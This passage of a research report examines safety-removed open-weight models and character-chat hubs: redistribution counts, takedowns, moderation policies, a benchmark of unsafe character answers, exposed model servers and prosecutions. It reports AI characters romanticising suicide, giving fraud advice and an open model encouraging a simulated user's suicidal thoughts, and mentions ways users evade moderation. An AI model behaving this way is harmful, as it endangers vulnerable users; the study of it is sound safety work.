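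Copying is more concentrated than stripping. The largest redistributor made 2,905 copies, an account called Triangle104 made 936, and an account that mostly converts ordinary models made 364. Together, these three accounts made 4,205 copies, or 51.5% of the total. Without them, 3,959 copies would remain, about 1.14 per original.

That figure is not enough to predict what would happen if Hugging Face closed all three accounts, because nobody knows how many of the models they copied have also been copied by others. Most of the popular models would still have a copy somewhere if other accounts had already copied them, but many obscure models would have none if these three accounts were the only ones copying them.

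Other people could also take over the largest account's work. Quantizing is largely automatic, and Lin and colleagues mention that Hugging Face offers a service that does it. But the account took more than two years of semi-automated work to make 2,905 copies, and its successors would have to win over the people who send it requests. One possible successor, the account that mostly converts ordinary models, describes itself as part of the same team.

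Closing that account would also delete tens of thousands of ordinary conversions from Hugging Face, since only 364 of its more than 26,000 models are safety-removed. Triangle104 was a narrower target, because safety-removed models made up 74% of its output.

The number of copies also depends on how people organise their files. Triangle104's *Llama*, a page that collects the account's models based on Meta's, lists six repositories for one model, one for each compression level. If the account did this for all its models, its 936 copies would represent only 156 models, and counting each model once would lower the overall average to about 2.13. Comparing accounts by number of repositories can be misleading, because an account that puts every compression level in one repository is already counted only once per model.

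### How reliable the counts are

GPT-5's sorting is the weakest part of 10a Labs' method. No one checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the search results, which shows that the search was broad but not that the results it kept were right. The search also missed any stripped model that lacked the telltale words and came from an account outside the 15.

Lin and colleagues tested a similar method on models they already knew to be censored or uncensored, and found that it mislabeled some of them. The uncensored models came from an online directory and from models tagged "Uncensored" on Hugging Face, and two specialists had identified the censored ones by reading their descriptions. Matching keywords labeled 74% of the models correctly, and asking a Llama model with 70 billion weights to read the descriptions labeled 85% correctly. GPT-5 is a stronger model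 and may do better, but these errors are a reason to treat 10a Labs' totals as approximate.

Their own method reached 99%. They mapped which models and datasets came from which others, then used a neural network to spread the known labels along the links. For example, a model trained on a dataset full of harmful replies is probably uncensored even if its page doesn't mention it. In July 2025 they applied this method to 17,104 models from Hugging Face and classed 11,598 as uncensored. They then tested 84 of these and judged them all uncensored, although on average the models answered only 69% of harmful requests.

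Lin and colleagues' total of 11,598 can't be compared directly with 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. About three-quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies. The total also includes models that never had safety training, while 10a Labs looked for models from which someone had removed it. Mistral 7B, the most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list with nearly 20 million downloads, never had safety training. On their figures, the ten most downloaded models account for about 47% of all downloads on the list, and several of the ten are early models that had no safety training to remove.

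Despite these differences, the two studies found similar amounts of copying. Lin and colleagues' figures work out to roughly three compressed copies for each model made in another way, somewhat above 10a Labs' average. But both studies covered the same hub over overlapping periods, so they counted some of the same repositories.

Neither study measures how many people use these models. A count of repositories gives the same weight to one that nobody opens as to one with a million downloads, and a download count includes both people who are just curious and people who chat with the model every night. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers of modified models received over 60% of downloads, which is better evidence of concentration than a count of repositories but still doesn't measure the number of users.

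### Applications use what is easy to install

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a safety-removed model. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document processors made up 16% each. Only 92 applications were for sexual role-play or stories, and they attracted little attention. But someone with SillyTavern can load a safety-removed model without writing any code, so the count misses hobbyists like Joel and doesn't show how many people use these models for role-play.

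10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers built them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, or to exploit the missing safeguards. It called all the others ambiguous. Lin and colleagues examined 229 applications on GitHub, found that most had benign purposes, and counted 14 (6%) as malicious, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling. Because the two studies defined "malicious" so differently, the 25% figure is weak evidence of how much crime the applications support.

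The finding about installation matters more for takedowns. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the automatic tool increased the supply of stripped models. It coincided with improvements to Ollama's registry, which lets developers install a model with a single command. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, and downloading directly from Hugging Face appears in 14%. Hartford's models, which are in Ollama's registry, power 499 applications, while models from the producer with 1,800 copies power only 109.

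10a Labs concludes that developers choose models that are easy to install, and that a larger supply makes less difference. This is plausible, but most of the evidence is a coincidence in timing. The study doesn't compare these applications with ones built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as fast. Searching GitHub for well-known model names would also tend to find applications that use those models. If the conclusion is right, removing one convenient entry from Ollama could affect more new applications than deleting hundreds of obscure copies from Hugging Face.

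### What the hubs' rules allow

Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025 and was still in force in October 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks platforms' terms. The policy bans sexual material involving minors. It also requires people, before they upload a model, to reduce the risk that others could use it to generate such material or "pro-terror material". ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a ban on content that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code".

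None of these clauses mentions models that never refuse requests. On a strict reading, they could still cover nearly all such models, since these models will try to write malware when asked. Lin and colleagues read the policy this way and describe uploading an uncensored model as a violation. On a narrower reading, an upload violates the policy only if the uploader built or advertised the model for a banned purpose.

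Hugging Face seems to follow the narrower reading. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Stokel-Walker questions how the company applies its policy, and says the question has become more pressing since Nvidia bought Hugging Face.

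Enforcement relies largely on complaints. Anyone who reports a repository must give a reason, and the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This is fair to the uploader, but it also gives everyone else time to save a copy. Lin and colleagues found that 16.5% of the uncensored models they studied had a "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which warns visitors but leaves the model available.

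The company could do more under its existing terms, which ConductAtlas says let it remove any content at its sole discretion. An older statement from Hugging Face lists milder steps, such as making a model less visible or requiring people to ask for access. These might be enough for someone like Joel, who wasn't specifically looking for an uncensored model.

Filtering is a less promising remedy. In a July letter about tools for making fake sexual images, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its reported statement that it could not filter prompts or outputs across the platform (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Those tools run on Hugging Face's site, but once someone downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware, the company has no access to the prompts or outputs and cannot filter them.

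Ollama's *Terms of Service*, last updated in March 2026, are shorter. They require users to be adults and to act lawfully, and forbid them to transmit "harmful, offensive, or illegal content". They allow Ollama to close accounts, and they include a procedure for removing material that infringes copyright. They contain nothing specific about models whose safeguards have been removed.

GitHub's rules are more specific about applications. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that encourage the use of AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub considers how a project's owner has configured and marketed it, so a project doesn't break the rule just by using a stripped model. Most of the applications that 10a Labs found, such as general chatbots and document processors, would probably be allowed.

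### The disappearance of Triangle104

Triangle104's account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs finished collecting data in early March 2026. The account had been the second-largest redistributor, with 936 compressed copies, so its removal looks like a good test of what a takedown achieves.

10a Labs presents the case as evidence that takedowns fail, writing that the account's models "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". But it doesn't say how many survived, where they are or how many people download them. It also doesn't say why the account disappeared. Hugging Face may have closed it, or the owner may have deleted it, in which case it wasn't a takedown.

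The account also seems to have been fairly quiet by then. On 5 March 2026, Triangle104's profile page listed one model published about a month earlier and none in the roughly six months before that. The safety-removed copies on that page had download counts between 3 and 22, although one on the account's Llama page had 157. A test with files that few people were downloading is weak evidence of what would happen if the largest redistributor disappeared.

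Triangle104 mostly compressed models that other people had stripped. Closing the account didn't remove the originals, so someone who wanted the same model could compress it again or look for another redistributor's copy. There may also be duplicates on other hubs. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found 33% of their uncensored models on at least one of five other hubs, mainly OpenCSG and ModelScope. If Triangle104's copies had spread at the same rate, about 310 of the 936 would still be available elsewhere. This is only a guess, but 10a Labs has no actual count.

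A takedown can fail more visibly when people know about it in advance. After Civitai, another hub, announced in 2025 that it would ban image models of real people, its users saved over 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. There is no sign that anyone saved and re-uploaded Triangle104's copies in this way, perhaps because so few people were using them.

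### Two readings of the same evidence

Takedowns arguably fail because copies persist. When a hub deletes an original, the copies it hosts remain. Even if it deletes those too, it can't remove copies from OpenCSG, ModelScope or people's own disks. Automated stripping makes this worse, since anyone with the company's original release can make a new version.

On the other reading, takedowns could work because copying is concentrated. Three accounts made half the copies, and Ollama's registry supplies a large share of the applications. 10a Labs itself calls redistribution "the ecosystem's narrowest point" and says changes there would affect availability more than action against the people who strip models would. Hubs may also be willing to cooperate. When Lin and colleagues reported their findings to the six hubs they studied, OpenCSG, which held 2,473 of the duplicates, promised to improve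 its service.

The readings are easier to reconcile if they describe different users. Someone determined to have a particular stripped model will almost certainly find a copy. Joel had no particular model in mind, and if his merge had been missing, he would probably have taken the next suitable result. A takedown would have protected him if that result was an ordinary model, but not if it was another uncensored merge. Deleting models one at a time therefore does little for people like him, while changing what appears near the top of a search could help much more.

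Existing counts can't show how many users are like Joel. Someone would have to follow a large takedown before and after it happened.

| What to measure | Result if takedowns fail | Result if takedowns work |
|---|---|---|
| Removed models that still have a copy on any hub a month later | Most of them | Few of them |
| Time until other accounts replace the missing copies | Days | Many months, or never |
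| Downloads of every version of a model, across all hubs | Hardly any change | A lasting fall |
| What people download instead | Another safety-removed model | An ordinary model |
| What developers do when a registry drops a model | Download the same model elsewhere | Use an ordinary model from the registry |

Outsiders could gather much of this. Hugging Face publishes download counts, so a researcher who recorded them regularly would have a baseline when the next large account disappeared. To learn what people downloaded instead, the researcher would need records that only the hubs hold.

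## What character-sharing platforms host and how they moderate it

When Ruth posted her version of Wren, she added a few paragraphs of text to a hub that already held a great many other characters. Most shared characters are harmless, and moderators have to find the harmful ones among them. People who make models with the safeguards removed usually say so, but a harmful character can look much like an ordinary one until someone talks to it.

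### What people publish

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers 2.1 million characters. Between July 2024 and January 2025, the researchers used software to visit the creators featured on Character.AI's home page, then the accounts those creators followed, and so on, collecting up to five random characters from each creator. They analysed the characters' greetings, keeping only those in English with more than 50 letters.

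At least 25.5% of the characters belonged to a fandom, such as one for an anime series, a video game or a pop group. A looser count, which included any matching name, raised the share to 53.8%. Outside the fandoms, romance was the most common subject, especially school crushes, arranged marriages and boyfriends who were jealous or distant. Lee and Joseph think most of the site is "relatively benign fanfiction" of a kind people have long written elsewhere.

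Lee and Joseph found that characters based on real people, mainly K-pop singers, athletes and internet celebrities, accounted for about 2.2 billion interactions. One of the ten most used characters was a psychologist, with 197 million interactions. They also found a group of greetings in which someone catches the user self-harming and offers comfort. Two annotators read 300 greetings each and judged that the user had less power than the other characters in 42.8% of them, and more in 16.8%. Lee and Joseph suggest that researchers study how this imbalance affects women who become attached to domineering male characters, though they add that romance novels have similar plots.

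About 48,000 characters, or 1.6% of the roughly three million collected, drew over 80% of the interactions. A company could have people review that many characters, but never all three million. A hub that only offers downloads can count how often people download a card, but not how long they talk to the character afterwards.

A greeting is also a limited guide to a character. Character.AI lets creators add a definition of up to 32,000 characters, but only 4% of the sample had one. The true share may be higher, since platforms often hide definitions from the public. Public profiles can also mislead. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls that Futurism's reporters found many characters on the site devoted to suicide. Their profiles often described them as skilled in prevention, but in conversation the characters romanticised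 suicide, so a moderator who read only the profiles might have approved them.

### Counts of harmful characters

For *Character Flaws* (2025), Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, searched five platforms (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for harmful characters that were live at the end of January 2025. It also studied the communities that make these characters, using posts from eight Reddit forums, message boards and public chat servers.

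On five platforms, Graphika found over 10,000 characters that sexualised minors. Nearly all were on Chub AI, the only one of the five that mainly shares cards, where 7,140 carried one kind of label and around 4,000 carried another. Graphika found just over 100 on the other four platforms.

That contrast probably exaggerates the difference between the sites. Graphika searched labels and descriptions without talking to the characters, so it could count only those whose creators described them fairly openly. Creators on stricter platforms disguise a character's age or use vague wording to get past moderators, and a search will miss many of these characters. Still, the 10,000 openly labelled characters on Chub AI show that it was doing little to enforce any rule against them. Its founder likewise told Weiss and Sternlicht that he moderated the pictures heavily and left the text alone.

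Violent extremist characters were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform out of tens or hundreds of thousands of characters. They included mass shooters, historical extremists and racist stereotypes. A few imitated a real victim of violence, apparently so that users could abuse him. Most of the mass shooter characters seemed to be made for erotic role-play rather than for spreading an ideology. Even a small number of these characters can seriously harm the families of the people they depict.

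Graphika gives no total for characters that encourage eating disorders or self-harm, but it describes several kinds. Some play a friend who shares and approves of the habit, and others play a harsh coach. Individual characters had thousands of chats. People in existing online communities made these characters and discussed them mostly on X and Tumblr, where they mentioned Character.AI more than any other platform. Character.AI was therefore popular with them despite its strict moderation, perhaps because it was easy to use and had a large audience.

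Graphika's analysts easily got the same harsh coaching from general-purpose chatbots, so removing these characters would not eliminate the behaviour. But a ready-made character saves users from having to ask for such coaching, and it may reach someone who would not have thought to ask.

### How characters answer unsafe questions

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) report the broadest test of characters' behaviour in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*. They tested 16 popular platforms with 5,000 questions from an existing safety benchmark, covering 16 categories, including fraud, manipulation, dangerous information and false beliefs.

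The researchers chose the 100 most popular characters on each platform and 100 others at random. They divided the full set of questions among the popular characters, 50 each, and then did the same with the random ones. They asked each question in a new chat, twice in a row because some characters have a fixed first reply. A separate model rated the combined answer from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as unsafe. The researchers also put the questions to ten ordinary models without a character, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B.

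The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for the ordinary models. Platform rates ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to about 80% for Joyland, while every ordinary model was below 25%. Character.AI was the third safest of the 16 platforms, and Chub AI was among the five least safe.

The researchers did not count sexual answers as unsafe when a character was meant for adults, so sexual role-play doesn't explain the gap. Characters meant to avoid sexual content failed 46% of the questions about it. The gap was especially wide on false beliefs and unfair stereotypes, where ordinary models almost never gave unsafe answers and the typical platform gave them about 60% of the time. A user who asks a character about vaccines may therefore get a worse answer than a plain chatbot would give.

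The study can't show why the platforms did so badly. Many use models fine-tuned for role-play, and Zhao and colleagues found that this fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Every model was also playing a character when it answered, which may have had the same effect. Running the same characters on the ten ordinary models would separate the two causes. Wei and colleagues used the harder questions in the benchmark, one at a time. Few people ask a romantic character for help with hacking, so 65.1% is not the share of normal conversations that go wrong. A test of single questions also doesn't measure dependence, which develops over weeks.

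Refusals made up a small part of the safe answers on most platforms. The same was true of Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which refused in under 10% of their safe answers but were much safer than any of the platforms. A model can turn a request toward something harmless while staying in the conversation, as Lu and colleagues also saw when they steered models toward the assistant character. A companion site could try to do the same without breaking the story every time a user says something alarming.

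### Which traits went with unsafe answers

Wei and colleagues then compared each character with the average for its own platform. They had a language model label the characters' traits from their profiles. They checked 100 characters by hand and agreed with 96% of the labels. In the table, +13 means that characters with the trait gave unsafe answers 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average.

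| Feature | Less safe than average | Safer than average |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Sex worker, villain, criminal, maker of adult content (all above +15) | Office worker, teacher, doctor or nurse |
| Personality | Cruel, vain, corrupt (about +13) | Humble, optimistic, diplomatic (about −10) |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy (+8), secret lover (+7) | Acquaintance (−5), friend (−4) |
| Feelings about the user | Dislike (+5) | Liking (−2) |
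| Build | Overweight (+5), tall (+3) | Weak (−8) |

A novelist would expect most of these results, such as criminal characters talking like criminals. The worry is that these characters were also more likely to give real advice on fraud and other crimes. The results for build are more surprising, since a character's weight has no bearing on whether it should explain a scam. Wei and colleagues suggest that models may associate size with threat, or that authors who write large characters also tend to write violent ones. The character's race made almost no difference, and male and female characters scored about the same.

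Wren, a kind herbalist, would probably do well on this test because a list of her traits would not include her lost instruction or her access to email.

The platform affected scores more than the character did. Average scores differed by up to about 40 points between platforms, while the typical gap between a cruel character and a humble one on the same platform was about 23 points. A company could therefore improve safety more by choosing a safer model and better filters than by only removing cruel characters.

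A platform that tightened its rules might lose some users. On 13 of the 16 platforms, the popular characters were less safe than the random ones, and on eight of those the difference was statistically significant. Users may prefer unsafe characters, or popular characters may tend to be dramatic. Wei and colleagues point out that, either way, a platform has less reason to tighten its rules if doing so would change its most popular characters the most.

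They also trained a program to predict from a character's traits whether it would be unusually unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged characters that were unsafe with the share of unsafe characters that were flagged, was 0.81 out of 1. But the researchers left out every character between the average and one standard deviation above it, and a real moderator would have to decide about those too. The scores used to train the program were also rough, because each was based on only 50 questions. A character that is truly unsafe 65% of the time would score below 58% or above 72% about a third of the time by chance. Predictions for single categories, such as fraud or defamation, were worse. The program could help a site decide which characters people should check first, or warn users, but a site that deleted characters based on its predictions would make many mistakes.

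### Moderating a chat and moderating a card

A company that hosts conversations can keep moderating a character after its creator publishes it. If Ruth had put Wren on such a platform, the company could have read Wren's whole definition, filtered each reply, and noticed that she kept recommending tea for serious symptoms. It could then have added a rule about illness to every character on the site. Deleting Wren would have ended all her conversations, including those with users who had talked to her for months.

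Moderators at a hub that offers cards for download can review only the text, and they usually do so only when the author uploads it. They don't know which model will play the character. The same card might run on a hosted model with safeguards or on Joel's merge, and the results of the platform tests suggest that the choice of model matters more than most of the card's content. Deleting a card also doesn't remove copies that users have already downloaded, and some of the cards Graphika found had links to outside collections where users could download more.

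Rules about text therefore work better for some harms than others. A card that sexualises a child or humiliates a real person is objectionable as written, so a moderator can judge it without knowing anything about the model. Bad medical advice and emotional dependence arise in conversation, so a hub can't find them by reading the card. Lee and Joseph make a similar point about Character.AI, even though it, unlike a hub, had access to the conversations. They write that it is easy to put a warning on a greeting that mentions self-harm but hard to control where the chat goes next.

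Frank labels help users find disturbing cards, but they also help users avoid them and let outsiders count them. If a hub only bans a label, authors can upload the same cards with vaguer labels, making them harder for moderators to spot. A hub that bans a label therefore also needs moderators who read the cards' text.

Cards have one advantage over hosted characters for cautious users who take the time to read them. Anyone with a card can open it and see every line, including a lorebook entry that might not take effect until the fiftieth message. Wei and colleagues note that most platforms don't show users a character's full definition.

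Companies that host models can close accounts, but some users get around this by using other people's API keys. Graphika found eight services that sold or passed on access to models through such keys. Closing an account then penalizes the key's owner, who may know nothing about the character, and the user can buy another key.

### Whether users moved to laxer sites

Character.AI tightened its rules in stages. Users said its filters grew stricter after a mother sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat. In 2026 it announced closer monitoring and better crisis support, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

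If strict rules push people toward worse sites, the effect should be visible here, because laxer sites were easy to find. Some users were interested in them. Graphika grouped the most popular posts from August 2024 to January 2025 on the eight Reddit forums it studied into five broad themes, one of which was recommendations of platforms with fewer restrictions. One of the forums, judging by its name, was for people who had left Character.AI. But Graphika chose forums where such talk was likely, and a recommendation doesn't show that anyone moved. The posts also predate the ban on minors.

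Traffic figures suggest that Character.AI users had large alternatives to move to. Wei and colleagues list JanitorAI at 102.8 million visits a month and Character.AI at more than 100 million. The 14 smaller platforms together had about 119 million. These are single readings, so they can't show whether the laxer sites drew users from Character.AI or attracted people who had never used it. Monthly figures from before and after November 2025 would be more useful, though they still wouldn't separate teenagers from adults.

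A year after the ban, about 2.1 million of the company's 21 million US accounts still belonged to registered minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). These figures don't settle the question either, because an account can stay open long after its owner has gone elsewhere, and some teenagers will have registered as adults.

Research on other bans gives a rough idea of what to expect. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's closure of two hateful forums in 2015. Many members stopped using the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The study did not follow people who left Reddit, but *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) did so for two communities that set up their own sites after Reddit acted against them. Both became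 less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the remaining members of one became more toxic.

Age limits may work less well. When US states began to require age checks on pornography sites, Lang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and most of the people searching were probably adults who disliked proving their age. Still, the results suggest that many people will switch when a similar site requires less proof of age.

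Character chat resembles the pornography case more than the Reddit one. Members leave a banned forum partly because they lose their audience, but chatting with a companion requires no other members, so users who switch sites lose little except their old conversations. Creators have more to lose because a new site may have fewer readers. A ban on minors probably stops casual users and moves some of the determined ones to sites with weaker safeguards. The size of each group is unknown, and local use is especially hard to study because opening a card at home leaves no public record.

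### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes lawsuits by several families whose teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the loss came from users leaving because of stricter rules.

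The platform stayed online, and users could export their data or delete their accounts. If no buyer had come forward, the company would have shut the platform down, taking millions of user-written characters offline. Someone with a card on their own disk doesn't face that risk. An author who had saved a character's text could have rebuilt the character as a card, but without the model that gave it its manner.

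Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winner of its sale auction, with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, which doesn't include the app or the chats. The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete them around the end of that month.

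Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories would go to the new owner so that people could carry on where they left off, but under-18s' accounts and associated data would not be transferred. The announcement doesn't explain whether that data includes characters that teenagers published and adults now talk to.

The exclusion of minors came after the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Hong reports that the original offer, from a company incorporated one day before Character.AI selected it, put no limits on how the buyer could use or resell the information, which included private chats, IP addresses and internal risk scores for users Character.AI had flagged. The attorneys general asked the court at least to keep children's conversations and other sensitive information out of the sale. The announced terms partly meet the request about children's conversations,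 but adults' conversations would still be sold.

The sale shows a privacy risk of hosted moderation. A company needs logs to notice that a user is in danger, and it may score users to decide whom to check. If the company fails, a court can sell those records as assets. Hobbyists who run characters at home often give privacy as a reason, and this case supports them, although the same records might have helped someone step in.

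### Image models of real people on Civitai

Payment firms can force a hub to make changes it has put off for years. Civitai hosts image models, including adapters that let a general model draw a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, counted almost 35,000 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, most on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

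Of these models, 96% depicted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the descriptions suggested that the makers wanted sexual images. Making an adapter took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The researchers noted that the models broke the hosting sites' terms, so the sites weren't enforcing their own rules.

In May 2025, Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site because of its explicit AI images. Within days, Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media reported that Civitai told users it had to do this to continue talks with other payment companies. Payment pressure explains why the site acted so quickly, but it was probably not the only cause, since Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

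The ban removed the models from the place where most people had found them, but it did not remove the copies people had already made through 15 million downloads. If the 5,000 or so models that users moved to Hugging Face were all in the Oxford count, about one in seven remained available there, and others may circulate privately. These numbers measure the supply of models. A count of the sexual images people made before and after the ban, or of the women depicted in them, would better measure whether it worked, but there is no such count.

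Similar pressure on a card site would achieve less. Someone who loses an adapter has to find another copy or collect the pictures and train it again. Ruth put her botany teacher into Wren with only a name and a few remembered sayings, and she could retype them if the hub deleted her card.

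## What is known about harm from privately run characters

Anyone can count the character cards on a public hub, but a chat that runs entirely on one computer is recorded only on that computer. Researchers have therefore had to rely on court cases and on machines whose owners left them open to the internet to learn what people do with local characters. The evidence on what local use protects comes mostly from people whose hosted companions companies changed or removed.

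### Machines left open to the internet

Many hobbyists run models with llama.cpp or Ollama, free programs that can also act as servers, so that someone can use a phone to chat with a model on a desktop computer. If the owner misconfigures the server, strangers can reach it too. On some llama.cpp servers, they can then read the latest prompts.

The security company UpGuard looked for such servers in March 2025 and reported about 400 online at any given time (UpGuard, 2025). Of these, 117 showed their prompts. Fifty of those displayed only a stock test question about the uncertainty principle, and 44 had no prompt. Most of the others also looked like tests. The three servers with by far the longest prompts were running elaborate erotic role-play, each on a different model with 70 to 72 billion weights.

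UpGuard recorded the prompts on two of the three once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages. It then compared the first 100 characters of each message and counted 108 scenarios. Five of them involved sexual content about children, all fictional.

The figure of five in 108 is unreliable. SillyTavern's default prompt opens with the names of the character and the user, so two people with the same card would count as two scenarios. A longer opening shared by several cards would merge them into one. UpGuard also doesn't say how many of the 952 messages came from the five scenarios. Several people may have shared each machine, perhaps as customers of a small chat site. Two hobbyists alone at home are an unlikely source, since few people play fifty characters in a day and a model of this size takes up about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, more than most home graphics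 cards can hold.

*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, is based on a much larger scan, which found 175,108 exposed machines running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Just over 48% ran models listed as able to use tools. At least 201 had a standard "uncensored" prompt that removes safety instructions.

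The 48% doesn't show how many owners have connected anything to their models, because many current models have that ability either way. The 201 machines are about one in 870, but the researchers call this a minimum because they could see only some of the prompts. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), prompts were visible for roughly a quarter of the models, and the researchers judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. That is just under 2% of all the models they observed, and the instructions of the other three-quarters are unknown.

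A prompt that could enable harm is also not proof that anyone was harmed. A SentinelOne director told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the published study describes possible attacks and doesn't document a victim. Entries in two AI incident databases overstate the findings. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* treats the harm as having already happened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1020* describes "hundreds" of role-play scenarios on the llama.cpp servers, but UpGuard counted 108.

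Neither scan shows what typical users do. Ollama by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so every machine in that sample belonged to someone who had changed the setting. Someone like Joel, who runs the front end and the model on the same machine, would not appear in it. About a third of the exposed machines were on the networks of large cloud companies, and another third were on telecom and residential networks. The researchers couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method, so an unknown number belonged to businesses or were used for testing. It is unclear whether the exposed machines make private use look better or worse than it is, because some of their owners run services for strangers, and people with something to hide have more reason than most to keep their computers closed to outside connections.

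### Sexual content about minors

Running a character locally adds little access to sexual role-play about children, because hosted services already offered it. Krebs on Security (2024) cites Fortune's January 2024 count of more than 500 such scenarios on Chub AI, which was selling access to its own chatbots. Running a character locally does add secrecy, because no company can see the chat or report it.

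The prosecutions in this area mostly concern images, and they suggest how much that secrecy matters. Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make realistic sexual images of children. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* adds that he had modified the model. But investigators found him through a hosted service. According to Techlicious, Meta flagged an image he had sent to a minor on Instagram and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which led to a search warrant. WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which the investigation began with a Grok account that NCMEC had flagged. If the two men had made their images at home and sent them to no one, the companies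 would have had nothing to report.

Other defendants had done more than generate pictures. In 2026 an Ohio jury convicted Cody Prater over both AI-generated images and videos of real children, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. Sussex Police found image-generating software in the case of a man whose collection dated back to 2016, before such software was widely used. AP's *British man sentenced to 18 years for using AI* describes Hugh Nelson, who sold custom images in online chatrooms and admitted encouraging the rape of a child. He used commercial 3D software with an AI function, so he didn't need an open-weight model or a character.

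These cases over-represent people who share material, collect real abuse images or use a hosted service, because investigators find people through those activities. The cases therefore can't show whether fictional role-play replaces abuse, as Chub AI's founder claims, or leads to it. Researchers would have to follow private users over time to find out, and few of those users would volunteer.

Court records may soon contain even less about private use. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), ruling that the US Constitution protects keeping such images at home when they don't show a real child. The charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor remain. The ruling concerns images, but prosecutors in that region would probably find it even harder to bring a case over a private text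 chat.

A Shanghai court convicted the developers of Alien Chat, a hosted companion app, of producing obscene content, in a verdict now under appeal. HaystackID reports that the evidence included an analysis of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users. If those users had run their characters at home, the company would have had no record of the chats, and investigators would have needed to seize each user's computer to get them.

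### Self-harm and dependence

The best-documented cases of serious harm to users involve hosted characters, such as those in the lawsuits against Character.AI. A local character could do the same harm, since Lu and colleagues saw an open-weight model encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. There would be no crisis message, age check or staff who might notice. The added risk of running a character locally therefore depends on how often a provider would have stepped in and helped, which varies greatly between services.

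Surveys of companion users contain almost no information about people who run characters on their own hardware. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that 33% of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) surveyed 467 people who used AI socially, of whom 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion, 19.7% a companion app and 5.4% an AI built into a social platform. These categories add up to 100%, so anyone with a local character either wasn't in the sample or was counted in one of the three categories.

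Interview studies also provide little evidence about privately run characters. The 15 people in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) talked about hosted apps, mostly Replika. One of the 13 people in relationships with an AI in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) listed Ollama, alongside ChatGPT and Grok. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users, a few of whom had custom setups.

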